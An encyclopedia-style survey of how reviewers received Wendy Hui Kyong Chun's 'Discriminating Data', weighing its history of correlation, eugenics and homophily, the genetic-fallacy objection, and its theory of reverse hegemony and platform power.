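# Reception and criticism of Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's "Discriminating Data"

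## What the book argues and who reviewed it

*Discriminating Data* (2021), by the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, examines how big data and machine learning sort people and where those sorting methods came from. Its central claim is that eugenics and racial segregation are built into these methods, so cleaner data alone would not make their results fair. Eugenics was the movement, named by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, to change a population by controlling who has children. Reviewers in sociology, media studies and the humanities have mostly praised the book, with reservations about its theory of power and its suitability for beginners.

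Chun, who directs the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Canada, studied systems design engineering and English literature, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Wendy Chun* profile. In SFU's *About Us*, she says she turned towards the humanities after the Montreal massacre, the 1989 murder of fourteen women at an engineering school, which left her with questions that engineering could not answer.

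MIT Press published the hardback on 2 November 2021 and a paperback on 5 March 2024. The book has four numbered chapters, one for each of its main concepts, with shorter theoretical interludes around them. Alex Barnett, a computational mathematician at the Flatiron Institute in New York, contributed five handwritten, chalkboard-style lessons. They cover correlation, magnetic polarization, principal component analysis, Bayes's theorem and linear discriminant analysis, and they assume only basic mathematics. Chun evidently wants readers to follow the techniques as well as her argument about them.

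### Discrimination beyond the data

Chun argues that discrimination lies in software's "procedure, prediction, and logic" as well as in the examples it learned from, which are the familiar explanation. The three terms refer roughly to the steps a program carries out, the forecasts it produces, and the assumptions that make those steps look sensible. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that facial recognition programs have difficulty identifying the gender of darker-skinned people, and Chun traces the fault to image collections full of Hollywood celebrities and university students. On her account, a more varied collection would not solve the whole problem.

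The introduction's most detailed illustration is the Chicago police's "heat list", which the department has since discontinued. The department set out to name the 420 people in the city most likely to kill or be killed, so that officers could visit those at the top. It considered people's acquaintances as well as their conduct. An arrest alongside someone who later became a gun victim counted as a "first-degree tie", no matter how long ago it happened. Police visited Robert McDaniel, who had a single misdemeanour conviction, because a childhood friend once arrested with him over marijuana had died in a shooting the year before. Chun argues that the list did not need race as an explicit factor, because in a city as segregated as Chicago a person's acquaintances already reflect it. She cites a 2016 study by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, that found no reduction in homicides.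 But people on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

This is good evidence that a procedure can discriminate even if it uses no racial variable and no false records. It is weaker evidence about statistics in general, because the department chose to treat an old joint arrest as a sign of danger, and a different choice would have produced a different list.

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for another, as a zip code can stand in for race. Because of proxies, Chun has no confidence in programs that simply leave race out, and she calls the thinking behind them "hopeful ignorance". She doesn't think putting race back in would be enough either, because in her view a program that recognises black faces more reliably does nothing to fix discriminatory policing.

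Some summaries of the book state its thesis more strongly than Chun does. The publisher's summary, posted with the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *“Discriminating Data” Book Discussion with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* (2021), describes polarization as a goal of big data and machine learning, not an error. The health humanities scholar Amanda Furiasse (2022), in *The Banality of Big Data*, takes the book to argue that discrimination is big data's "primary product". Chun herself declines to condemn the tools as "inherently eugenicist" and proposes to explore their limitations and possibilities by engaging with their logic. A harmless use of regression would therefore rebut the strong version of the thesis but barely affect the weaker one.

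### From correlation to recognition

The argument runs through four concepts, and correlation comes first. In statistics, correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. For pairs of measurements (xᵢ, yᵢ) with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large and positive when above-average values of x go with above-average values of y. The denominator rescales the result so that the units cancel and r always falls between −1 and 1.

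Suppose five people spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 evenings a week on a video site (x) and make 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 purchases there (y). Both averages are 3. The distances from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for x and −1, −2, 1, 0, 2 for y. Multiplying them pair by pair gives 2, 2, 0, 0, 4, which add up to 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for x and 10 for y, and the square root of 10 × 10 is 10. The correlation coefficient is therefore r = 8/10 = 0.8, a strong positive correlation.

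Linear regression goes further and fits a straight line to the data so that one quantity can be used to predict the other. Here the line is y = 0.6 + 0.8x, which predicts 5.4 purchases for a sixth person who spends six evenings on the site. The line would be the same whether watching led to buying, buying led to watching, or a third factor such as income caused both.

Some enthusiasts for big data counted this indifference to causes as a strength. The media theorist Alexander Galloway, in *Big Bro*, begins his review with Chris Anderson's 2008 *Wired* article, which declared that "correlation is enough", and treats that idea as central to what Chun is attacking. She objects first that sorting people by their likeness to others carries old inequalities forward, since the records come out of an unequal past. Her second objection is that once a company or a police force acts on the groups, it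 helps to bring about the behaviour it predicted. The sociologist David Beer (2021), in *Book Review*, notes that the second point was already established in critical data studies, and credits Chun with renewing it by placing it within a wider set of discriminatory practices. The charge of eugenics has a more literal basis, since Galton himself developed methods like correlation and regression, as The Nation (2023) recounts.

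Homophily, the second concept, is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. Network scientists use it as an assumption for grouping users. Correlation supplies the measure of likeness, and homophily supplies a reason for treating likeness as the natural basis on which to put people together. A platform built on that assumption shows users more of their own kind, they form more ties with that kind, and the next round of data makes the assumption look truer than before. This is the sense in which homophily, for Chun, "reveals and creates boundaries" at once. Furiasse draws attention to the part that comfort plays: the company of similar people is pleasant, and so the sorting passes for something innocent. Chun's own version is harsher. She writes that homophily launders hate into love, because people can show love for their "own" by fleeing when others arrive. (Galloway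 labels this second theme "discrimination", meaning the step that separates data along a norm, and discusses homophily under it.)

Groups of this kind help with prediction only while their members behave as expected. Chun argues that platforms encourage this through what she calls algorithmic authenticity, validating users and training them to be transparent and predictable. Her third chapter moves from reality television to recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on what similar users chose. In her account, platforms accustom people to small indiscretions that bring their private and public selves into line. These disclosures bind the groups together, on the presumption that people are most predictable when their feelings are strong. Chun thinks users can still question the script, because they are "characters, rather than marionettes".

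The reviewers illustrate authenticity with different kinds of examples. Furiasse uses logging in, where users must prove that they are real. Bea Wohl (2024), in a review also titled *Discriminating Data*, uses Donald Trump, whose air of authenticity owed more to style than to content. The concept has to cover both, although a log-in check establishes who somebody is and a convincing television performance does not. It is most persuasive where a platform combines the two, as when a verified account and a steady stream of personal disclosure feed the same profile.

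Recognition, the last of the four, also has two meanings: the technical identification of people and the social acceptance of an identity. Users who display a consistent self give a program a pattern to recognise, and they also want other people to acknowledge that self. Chun cites a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition program, which wrongly identified 28 of them as criminals. Members of visible minorities made up 39 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress. Chun concludes that software can pick out minorities too readily as well as too poorly. However, a more accurate program would make fewer of these errors. The Chicago list, where officers found exactly the man they were looking for, better supports her claim that accuracy is no cure. Chun also connects social recognition to "reverse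 hegemony", a majority built by joining angry minorities through their shared opposition to the "mainstream".

Reviewers differ a little over how the four concepts are connected. Galloway presents a sequence in which the data are paired, separated, authenticated as a group identity and finally recognised. Furiasse ties homophily, authenticity and recognition directly to correlation, and Beer likewise gives correlation much of the "gluing work". Either way, the book's argument depends heavily on its account of correlation. If correlation were a neutral tool that eugenicists merely happened to develop, the case against the other three concepts would need separate support.

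### The reviewers and their verdicts

The remaining reviewer, N. Katherine Hayles, is a scholar of literature, science and technology whose list of *Articles* ranges from Shakespeare to machine reading. In *Approximating Algorithms*, Hayles (2022) starts from the book and offers seven "approximations" to a solution, ranging from eliminating bias to a new understanding of how humans and computational media live together. Her essay brings the number of known reviews to five.

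| Reviewer and field | Venue and date | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, sociology, University of York | *LSE Review of Books*, 22 November 2021 | Very favourable; perhaps the most telling book yet on data and discrimination |
| Galloway, media studies, New York University; also a programmer | *b2o*, undated | Admires the technical detail; doubts the theory of power |
| Furiasse, health humanities, Nova Southeastern University | *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, October 2022 | Favourable; an important contribution to digital medical ethics |
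| Hayles, literature, science and technology | *History and Theory*, December 2022 | Favourable; important tools for understanding and changing algorithms |
| Wohl, University of the Arts London | *Information & Culture*, 2024 | Essential for a theory of resistance, but not a first book on the subject |

Beer's review can look like several because the London School of Economics reposted the same text on three of its blogs. It appeared on the Impact of Social Sciences blog on 11 December 2021, on the European politics blog on 19 December, and also on the American politics blog.

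Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no review in a newspaper or general magazine, and none by a statistician or machine-learning researcher, though such a review could easily be in a specialist journal or behind a paywall. The nearest pieces are two essays on the same history of statistics and eugenics, neither of which reviews Chun's book. Aubrey Clayton's *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (2024) appeared in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Mao wrote *How statistical is eugenics?* (2026) as someone who routinely uses regression and correlation.

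The gap matters more for the book's technical claims than for its account of platform culture or political identity, which scholars of media and society are well placed to judge. Their praise is much weaker evidence on whether current learning methods inherit anything from Galton beyond some formulas. Galloway, who programs, comes closest to a technical reader. He credits Chun with "technical sophistication", but his criticism concerns power, not prediction. Barnett knows the mathematics, but he illustrated the book and is hardly an independent judge of it. There is no published evidence that specialists examined the argument, so the lack of technical objections in the reviews doesn't show that they found it sound.

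## The history of correlation and homophily

Chun's case against correlation and homophily is a genealogy, a history meant to show how the origins of a method or idea still affect its present use. Chun therefore has to establish who invented correlation and why, and also connect the invention to what a recommender system or a police list does now. That connection is the part of her case most open to dispute.

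### Galton, Pearson and eugenics

Galton came to statistics through heredity. According to Literary Hub's *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising*, he wanted to know why tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and why a population still stays much the same from one generation to the next. He called the first effect "regression". It was a problem for his politics, because if exceptional parents had less exceptional children, encouraging only the most successful people to breed might not produce the population he hoped for.

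Galton at first looked for a cause and, in Clayton's telling, supposed that children inherit partly from remote and more ordinary ancestors, who pull them back towards the average. He then noticed that the pattern also held in reverse, with very tall children tending to have parents closer to the average. Inheritance from remote ancestors could not explain that.

Simple arithmetic explains regression toward the average. Suppose that the heights of fathers and sons vary equally and correlate at r = 0.5. The best straight-line prediction then puts a son half as far from the average as his father, so if a father is 10 centimetres above average, his son's predicted height is 5 centimetres above. The same is true in reverse, so if a son is 10 centimetres above average, his father's predicted height is 5 centimetres above. Any positive correlation weaker than 1 produces regression in both directions,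 whatever its cause. Galton gave up his causal theory and coined the word "co-relation" for the tendency of two quantities to vary together.

Galton's protégé Karl Pearson, for whom the usual correlation coefficient is named, made correlation the centre of a philosophy of science. Pearson held that nobody can prove causes and that science should only describe. Clayton shows that he soon broke this rule. In 1904 Pearson published an analysis of teachers' ratings of the mental characteristics of thousands of pairs of siblings. The ratings correlated about as strongly as height or eye colour did, so he concluded that mental traits were inherited too. He then advised Britain to change the relative fertility of its "good" and "bad" stocks. But siblings usually share a home as well as ancestors, and a correlation between them cannot separate the effects of the two.

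Pearson did try to measure the effects of environment. The historian M. Eileen Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, describes a 1910 lecture in which he compared two sets of correlations. Those between siblings' physical traits ran from 0.43 to 0.65, while those between children's traits and their circumstances, such as a child's weight and the father's wages, ran from 0.00 to 0.11. Pearson declared that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. Magnello, who otherwise defends him, thinks he put too much weight on these figures, since poorly constructed variables or an unrepresentative sample could also have produced low correlations.

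### Chun's step to prediction

Chun connects this history to the present through the idea of a selected past. Eugenicists, on her account, reconstructed a past that suited them and tried to breed a future that would repeat it, treating whatever people learned in their lifetimes as noise. Data analysts now train models on selected records and count a model as correct when it reproduces them. If the records are racist, a model must make racist predictions to count as correct. Chun adds that both groups collected data especially on the poor and treated the world as a laboratory. But she notes that eugenicists wanted to improve a nation, whereas today's platforms sort people into like-minded neighbourhoods.

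Ronald Fisher, who succeeded Pearson in the Galton chair of eugenics, developed linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. Chun says he meant it to discriminate between races and species, and she places it among the origins of facial recognition. She also traces the five-factor personality model, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used, to factor analysis by Charles Spearman, Hans Eysenck and Raymond Cattell, all of whom she calls discredited eugenicists.

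These examples establish that data scientists inherited methods from eugenicists, but not that they inherited the purpose too. Chun herself notes a break. Galton wanted to find favourable deviations from the average and increase them, while modern linear regression fits the line that leaves the smallest deviations. Her point about repeating the past doesn't really depend on eugenics either, because any method that forecasts from records has this weakness, whoever invented it.

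### The housing study behind homophily

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton first published the word "homophily" in their 1954 essay "Friendship as Social Process". Their evidence came from two American housing projects that a Columbia University team under Merton had surveyed in the 1940s. One was all white, and the other, Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh, which they called "Hilltown", was about half Black and half white.

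Chun co-wrote two articles on this study's archive, *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) and *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021). The articles are hardly an independent check on her book, but they include enough of the original numbers for readers to judge for themselves.

The team interviewed one member of almost every household, asking more than a hundred questions, and had each person name their three closest friends. For the essay, Lazarsfeld and Merton relied on two of the questions about race: whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether they got along in this one. "Liberals" answered yes to both and "illiberals" no to both. "Ambivalents" opposed mixed housing but said it was working here. Among white residents, 34 per cent were liberal, 21 per cent illiberal and 45 per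 cent ambivalent.

Kurgan and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the liberals' friendships were with other liberals, compared with the roughly 34 per cent expected if opinions had no bearing on friendship. Illiberals also seemed to favour their own kind, but the evidence was very thin. Albrecht and colleagues found 12 friendships between illiberals, where chance predicted 9. In its own unpublished report, the team warned that such small numbers could not support reliable estimates, although this warning did not cover friendships between liberals.

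The essay left out the Black residents, 88 per cent of whom were liberal. Lazarsfeld and Merton explained that too few illiberal or ambivalent Black residents had friends in the project to allow a comparison. Albrecht and colleagues reply that liberal Black residents named ambivalent friends 28 times, and ambivalent Black residents named liberal friends 22 times, more than some of the totals the essay used for white residents.

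Segregated housing also shaped the results. Black and white tenants at Addison Terrace lived in separate buildings, except for one building where they lived on separate floors. Three quarters of the friendships the team analysed were women's, and the women had made most of their friends in or near their own building. The almost total separation of friendships by race is therefore weak evidence about whom tenants would have chosen as friends if they had lived side by side.

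Lazarsfeld then turned the survey into a general model. Because the team had interviewed people only once, he had to imagine how friendships changed over time. He supposed that people who agree find each other's company rewarding and stay friends, while those who disagree drift apart. Ambivalents, the largest white group, would eventually have to take a side. Yet the same essay treated homophily as a descriptive concept, not an explanation, and the unpublished report of 1949 had described it as "not a fixed tendency".

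Chun's main charge is that network scientists later dropped these qualifications and made homophily an axiom. There is some support for this in a leading textbook, quoted by Albrecht and colleagues, that presents racially uniform neighbourhoods as an effect of homophily. It leaves out the government programmes that helped white Americans to buy homes and made it almost impossible for Black Americans to do so. Albrecht and colleagues make the same complaint about the field's standard review article, *Homophily in Social Networks* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001). That example is less convincing, because the causes of homophily they list from it begin with geography and include family ties and organisations. The review also cites studies from 1929 that found homophily among schoolchildren, before Lazarsfeld and Merton named and modelled it.

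### What the reviewers praise, and two paraphrases

Three reviewers single out this history for praise. Beer admires the historical detail, "particularly on statistics and eugenics", and thinks it gives the book a depth of context that leads to its other insights. In his view, the concept of correlation lets Chun treat grouping people by data as a practice with a long political past.

Furiasse values the parallel between eugenics and big-data surveillance, and applies it to medicine. She worries that companies increasingly study drugs after approval, using the public as their subjects, and gives the painkiller OxyContin as an example of harm that came to light too late. In her view, the history also raises the question of who is morally responsible for a decision that somebody made by following the data. This is a useful extension of the book, but it rests on a shared willingness to experiment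 on people and does not depend on Galton's work on correlation.

Wohl contrasts Chun with writers who collect present-day examples of discriminatory technology. Chun goes back to the founding research, which Wohl likens to "source code for today's technosociety", and treats the past as a warning about the future rather than something that determines it. None of the three compares Chun's genealogy with other histories of statistics, so their praise for what it contributes to her argument is not evidence that it is accurate.

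Two reviewers misstate this history. Galloway writes that eugenicists such as Galton and Pearson originally developed both correlation and homophily. Chun credits them with correlation and linear regression, but she traces homophily to studies of white residents' attitudes towards biracial public housing. The mistake is understandable, because she also says that homophily was an "aspiration" for eugenicists, who wanted like to reproduce with like. That aspiration was a policy for breeding, whereas Lazarsfeld and Merton were describing friendships.

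Wohl says that people used the homophily studies to justify segregated housing and "white flight", the departure of white households from areas where Black families were moving in, but evidence from the 1950s suggests otherwise. Albrecht and colleagues note that Merton signed the social scientists' statement supporting desegregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools. Kurgan and colleagues describe how the housing advocate Catherine Bauer cited the Addison Terrace research in 1951 when she questioned whether a strong neighbourhood needed similar residents. Chun does say that homophily can serve to justify inequality, but she is criticising what the concept became.

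### The genetic-fallacy objection

The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a claim or method only by where it came from. None of these reviewers raises it, but it is the obvious objection to a genealogy of statistics, and it runs as follows:

1. Galton and Pearson developed correlation in the service of eugenics.
2. What a method computes, and how reliably, does not depend on its developers' purposes.
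3. The eugenic origin of correlation is therefore no reason, by itself, to think that its present uses are eugenic or unfair.

The second premise seems correct, at least mathematically, because the formula gives the same r whatever the numbers measure. Five pairs of numbers that give 0.8 for evenings online and purchases would still give 0.8 if they recorded rainfall and umbrella sales.

Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression line, is also older than eugenics. It picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the data. According to Utah State University, Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1809, before Galton was born. *The ideologues* (2022), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's website Why Evolution Is True, quotes an unnamed colleague who says Galton did not use it. Chun's statement that British eugenicists developed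 linear regression therefore needs qualifying, because Galton named regression and applied it to heredity but did not invent the standard technique for fitting the line.

Coyne was criticizing an earlier article by Clayton, not Chun's book, and he also disputes the first premise. He notes that Pearson devised the chi-squared test, which checks whether data fit a theoretical distribution, after puzzling over measurements of crab shells, and jokes that if this was eugenics, it was the eugenics of crabs. In that article, Clayton had already pointed out that one of Pearson's first examples used ancient skulls, from which Pearson inferred the presence of two races.

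Magnello offers a more careful challenge to the first premise. Pearson ran two laboratories at University College London, one for biometrics (the statistical study of living things) and one for eugenics. They had separate funding and journals and largely separate methods, and he planned to put them at opposite ends of a floor. He took over the eugenics laboratory in 1907 reluctantly, as a favour to Galton, and told him biometric methods did not suit what he wanted. Its staff worked mainly with family pedigrees and actuarial death rates. Magnello concedes they also used correlation, but as a supplement.

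Clayton argues that statistics and eugenics were inseparable for Pearson. When Pearson retired, the university decided to split the subjects into separate departments, and he objected that this made no sense. Clayton overstates the case by claiming that the eugenics chair was Pearson's only academic post there, since Magnello records that he had already been professor of applied mathematics for 27 years. But Pearson's words support Clayton's main point. The teaching slides *Statistics and eugenics* quote a 1912 lecture in which he said that applying Darwinism to human problems had for years been the "raison d'etre" of his statistical work. Magnello also quotes his promise that the *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal for "the scientific study of Racial Problems", would take a biometric approach.

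Both accounts can be largely right, because Magnello describes how Pearson organised his work and Clayton describes what Pearson thought it was for. The first premise is therefore true of much, but not all, of Pearson's statistics, and whether the objection succeeds depends on the second.

### The replies

Chun denies holding the view under attack. She declines to "condemn these tools as inherently eugenicist" and writes that the history of correlation matters "not because it predisposes all uses of correlation towards eugenics" but because correlation works by making the future match a selected past. This position avoids the fallacy, but she does not keep to it. A few pages later she writes that correlation "contains within it the seeds of manipulation, segregation and misrepresentation", and in a later chapter she says the continued use of Pearson's coefficient shows the "enduring legacy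 of eugenics". If we read these lines literally, she is judging the formula by its origins.

Clayton goes further. He thinks the founders designed correlation to be mistaken for causation, so that eugenic conclusions would seem to come straight from the data. On this view, inferring causation from correlation was the intended use, so it is wrong to call it a "misuse". This is hard to believe of the original idea, since by Clayton's own account Galton arrived at correlation after his causal explanation had failed. The claim fits Pearson's rhetoric much better.

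The philosopher Lily Hu (2025), in *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?*, directly challenges the second premise. Like Clayton, she writes about statistics in general and does not discuss Chun. She starts from the fact that data support a conclusion only when combined with background assumptions, which the data cannot supply. Scientists judge those assumptions partly by what seems reasonable to them and their colleagues, so the society around a science can affect its results even when the arithmetic is correct.

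Hu's example is an 1894 dispute over why Black prisoners in the United States died at higher rates than white ones. The prison doctor M. V. Ball blamed poverty and living conditions. The statistician Frederick Hoffman insisted the differences were "physical and permanent". Hoffman's conclusion followed only if no difference in living conditions could explain the gap, and most of his contemporaries were willing to assume that. In 1896 the American Economic Association published his book on the subject, and he became the recognised expert. Hu doesn't think Ball's method alone could settle the dispute either, because he too needed assumptions that his opponents would not grant.

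This is the best of the three replies because it explains how someone can draw a racist conclusion from a correct coefficient. But Hoffman's assumptions were part of how he interpreted the figures, and someone else can use the same formula without them. To find eugenics in a current system, a critic would have to show that its designers or users rely on a eugenic assumption, such as the belief that differences between groups are innate. A program that recommends films to people with similar tastes doesn't need such an assumption.

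The historical argument is stronger for homophily than for correlation, because homophily is itself an assumption about people. When engineers build a network on the premise that similar people naturally connect, they adopt a simplified version of what Lazarsfeld and Merton reported, without the segregated buildings or the missing Black residents. Designers who know this history can test the premise and replace it where it fails. Eugenicists developed correlation and used it to argue for selective breeding, but that history alone doesn't show that any present use of it is wrong. The historical claim that holds up is therefore narrower than the book's strongest statements.

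## The theory of power, the method and the writing

Chun uses correlation and homophily to explain how platforms group people, and the "transgressive hypothesis" to explain why so many self-described rebels end up in those groups. The hypothesis is her name for the belief that breaking norms is in itself freedom and democracy. In her account, this belief spread after the Second World War, when Nazism and Stalinism had made conformity look like the root of tyranny and being different look like a safeguard against it.

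The name echoes the "repressive hypothesis", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the belief that the nineteenth century silenced talk about sex. Foucault argued that the period produced a great deal of such talk, which helped institutions manage people. Galloway sees Chun as making a parallel claim, that rebellion also became a way of managing people.

### From rebellion to reverse hegemony

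Chun's main illustration is the television advertisement that launched Apple's Macintosh in 1984, directed by Ridley Scott. A Big Brother figure lectures rows of shackled men from a huge screen until a woman in bright running clothes smashes the screen with a sledgehammer. In the book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun compares the runner to Silicon Valley's elite, who cast themselves as rebels freeing their "enslaved" peers. She quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said in 2018 that his industry ran everything and had "absolutely won". People in the industry could still think of themselves as underdogs, however wealthy they were.

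Rebellion also suits advertisers. In *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a Cogut Institute for the Humanities interview from before the book came out, Chun explains that knowing someone likes Harry Potter is not very useful, because so many people do. A liking for the offbeat comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* is more informative. If 900 of a platform's 1,000 users like Harry Potter and 50 like *Napoleon Dynamite*, learning that a user likes Harry Potter rules out only 100 people, while learning that they like *Napoleon Dynamite* rules out 950. If those 50 people share other tastes as well, the platform can guess fairly well what each of them will click on. Chun concludes that constant calls to transgress make people more predictable.

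However, liking an unusual film breaks no rule and is deviant only in the statistical sense. The example therefore explains why advertisers value rare tastes, but not why they would value defiance. To explain that, Chun needs a separate mechanism: outrage attracts clicks, and platforms earn money from clicks. Furiasse accepts this part of the argument and adds that online deviance is therefore partly a scripted performance, since holding people's attention on the internet requires offensive material.

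The political result is reverse hegemony. Hegemony, an idea Chun takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, once meant that various minorities formed a majority by accepting a dominant worldview, as most Greek city-states accepted Athenian values. In reverse hegemony, minorities form a majority by opposing the mainstream, and each keeps its own grievance or stigma. For example, three groups that each have 18 per cent of the voters could disagree about taxes, religion and trade but form a 54 per cent majority because they all despise the established parties.

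One of Chun's examples is incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They believe their looks condemn them to rejection, and they make this supposed inferiority the centre of their identity. They also refuse to be "normies", or ordinary people, but when enough people refuse to be normal, they form a norm of their own. Wohl picks out the simpler case of Fox News, which complains about the "mainstream media" while being the most watched channel in the United States.

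The word "majority" has to be read loosely here, because Donald Trump, a central figure in the book, won the 2016 election with fewer votes than his opponent. Chun is more careful in her closing summary, where she describes dominant groups that break up into angry minorities and then regroup around a common enemy.

Galloway, who calls reverse hegemony "a lovely phrase", gives a rough chronology of it. For the generation of 1968, being "alternative" meant being on the left. Companies and centre-left governments then adopted the language of rebellion, and opposition to them moved to the right. He notes that other writers had already described this reversal, among them Angela Nagle in *Kill All Normies* (2017) and Mark Fisher in a 2013 essay. Chun's contribution is mainly to connect it to how platforms sort their users.

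### Galloway on good and bad difference

Galloway's criticism concerns what Chun would put in place of this kind of rebellion. Part of it is about how she uses the word "difference", and it goes roughly like this:

1. Chun condemns people who ignore difference. One of them is the internet activist John Perry Barlow, whose 1996 declaration of independence for cyberspace spoke for a bodiless "we". Chun objects that this "we" erased the people of colour who were already online and valued the internet as a place for their own communities.
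2. She also condemns companies that sort people by difference, dividing them into ever smaller groups.
3. Yet she praises a life lived "in difference", often drawing on the experience of marginalised people.
4. Difference is therefore bad when a company exploits it and good when people live in it, and what separates the two is a moral judgement.

For this reason Galloway calls the book a "moral tale", though he suspects that Chun would object to the word "moral". Moral judgement is hardly a defect in a book about discrimination. The criticism matters more if readers cannot tell which kind of difference a new case involves, and Galloway does ask how anyone could tell.

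Galloway also thinks Chun relies too heavily on a story she has just criticized. She shows how technology companies took over the story of the rebel against the norm, but in his reading her own hopes also assume that power imposes norms and difference escapes them. Galloway calls himself a "recovering Deleuzian", after the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and is used to thinking of power as unruly and multiple. On that view, a billionaire who breaks rules and calls it disruption is exercising power by defying norms, so defying norms is no protection against him. But Galloway admits that Chun's more traditional picture of power also persuades him, so he is weighing two theories of power rather than correcting a simple mistake.

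Galloway's example of the inconsistency is the Apple advertisement. Chun notes that the runner is a white woman interrupting an audience of white men, but Galloway thinks she makes too little of this, because feminists and queer activists have told the same story of breaking free from norms. Chun has a partial answer in her introduction, where she describes Silicon Valley's hero-rebels as being "in drag". Powerful men use the runner to present themselves as rebels. This explains why Apple used her, but not how feminists can go on using a story that Apple has used to sell computers.

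Galloway's own proposals have a similar weakness, since he too places his hopes in departures from a norm. In *Interventions in Digital Cultures*, a collection that includes interviews with both him and Chun, he complains that programmers value efficiency above almost everything else, and he admires artists who make computers work in ways nobody intended.

### Imposed and lived difference

One possible reply to Galloway is that a company imposes difference on people, while "living in difference" is something people do themselves. Chun gives the best example on the podcast Digital Alchemy (31 January 2023), where she tells the communication scholar Moya Bailey about the Black residents of the housing project from which Lazarsfeld and Merton developed the concept of homophily. In the archived interviews, these residents favoured mixed housing because it gave them good homes on equal terms for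 the first time. They felt a kind of indifference towards their white neighbours and were content to live alongside them. Chun often plays on the word "indifference", and told the Cogut Institute that she uses it to mean living in difference, not a failure to care.

The distinction works well for the Chicago police list, since nobody chose to be on it, but badly for incels, who choose their own label. Chun calls their sense of inferiority "seemingly self-imposed", yet she plainly doesn't regard them as a model of living in difference. So the test can't only be whether a group chose its own boundary.

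It makes more sense to ask what people do with the boundary. Incels turn it into hatred of women, whereas the tenants shared a housing project with people unlike themselves. Chun's coda supports this reading. She writes that living in difference means starting from conflict instead of running away from it, and that freedom has to be freedom for all. One hard case is a support group that admits only women who have survived violence. It also keeps others out, and to defend it one has to consider who holds power over whom. So Galloway is right that the judgement is moral, but Chun gives reasons for it that readers can apply.

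The housing example also weakens Galloway's claim that Chun depends on the story of the rebel. These tenants wanted decent homes, which a public programme had provided, and that wish was not transgressive. Chun's remarks to Bailey about Canada also count against the claim. She says that sitting on a policy committee led by a former chief justice helped her see the "efficacy of structures that you've been critiquing", and that she moved back partly because of the country's commitment to public education and health care. Someone who thought freedom lay in escaping norms would be unlikely to say this. However, these comments come from an interview, and Galloway was judging the book.

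Chun had met a version of his objection before she published *Discriminating Data*. In an interview in *Interventions in Digital Cultures*, Martina Leeker asks her whether telling people always to be different might serve market-minded government. Chun agrees that it might, because "there is no position that is not compromised", and adds that queer theory cannot be the solution to everything. Her answer is candid, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a form of difference has started to serve the system it opposes.

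### Where reverse hegemony fits

Beer has a narrower doubt about reverse hegemony, which is a way of building political majorities. He thinks it stands "a little outside" the account of power in most of the book, where power works through data infrastructure, meaning the databases, measures and platforms that organisations use to sort people. He finds it plausible that targeting people separately makes a shared worldview less likely. But the further claim that data reverse hegemony surprises him, because splitting people into groups doesn't join them together again.

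He allows that the two ideas may be compatible, and wonders whether reverse hegemony results from the infrastructure or helps it to work. In a newsletter post, *How data discriminate*, he says the concept could be important.

An episode from Chun's introduction suggests how it could be both. In 2017 reporters from the investigative news organisation ProPublica tested Facebook's advertising system with the audience category "Jew hater". To enlarge the audience, Facebook suggested adding "How to burn Jews" and "Second Amendment", a reference to the constitutional right to bear arms. Facebook's infrastructure was joining small groups into a coalition without a politician's help. If the people in that coalition click on the same inflammatory material, their clicks give the infrastructure new data that link the groups more closely and make it easier for the next advertiser to reach them together.

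But an audience for an advertisement is not yet a political majority, because somebody still has to give the groups a common enemy and turn their anger into votes. Chun discusses Cambridge Analytica, which claimed to do this by finding and exploiting clusters of voters. Furiasse points out that nobody verified its claim to have predicted and shaped voting in 2016. The Fox News example suggests that a broadcaster can rally people against the mainstream by fairly old-fashioned means. Beer's two pictures of power are compatible, but Chun has not shown that reverse hegemony needs data infrastructure, or how much such infrastructure adds to it.

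### Engineering and the humanities

The reviewers are happier with Chun's method than with her theory of power. Galloway praises her for "engaging directly with statistics, probability, clustering algorithms" as well as with big ideas such as love and identity. Wohl thinks the book's strength comes from combining disciplines, and contrasts it with purely theoretical works that take less interest in how technology operates.

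Chun describes the origin of this method in the *Digital Alchemy* interview. She had trained in control systems, which in engineering measure a result, compare it with a target and correct any difference, as a thermostat does. Cultural theorists use "control" differently, for instance in writing about a "control society" that steers people continuously instead of confining them. Chun realised that the two meanings didn't match, and began to ask why they had seemed to. She came to think that disciplines were already borrowing from each other and "mistranslating ideas in really fruitful ways".

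Arguing from a shared word is a good way to find questions, but it is a risky way to answer them. "Discrimination" in statistics means telling groups apart, which can be harmless. Fisher's best-known demonstration of his discriminant method, for example, separated species of iris. To connect that meaning with racial discrimination, a writer has to show what happens when an institution applies the method to people, as Chun does with the Chicago list. Where she relies mainly on the shared word, the connection is only suggestive.

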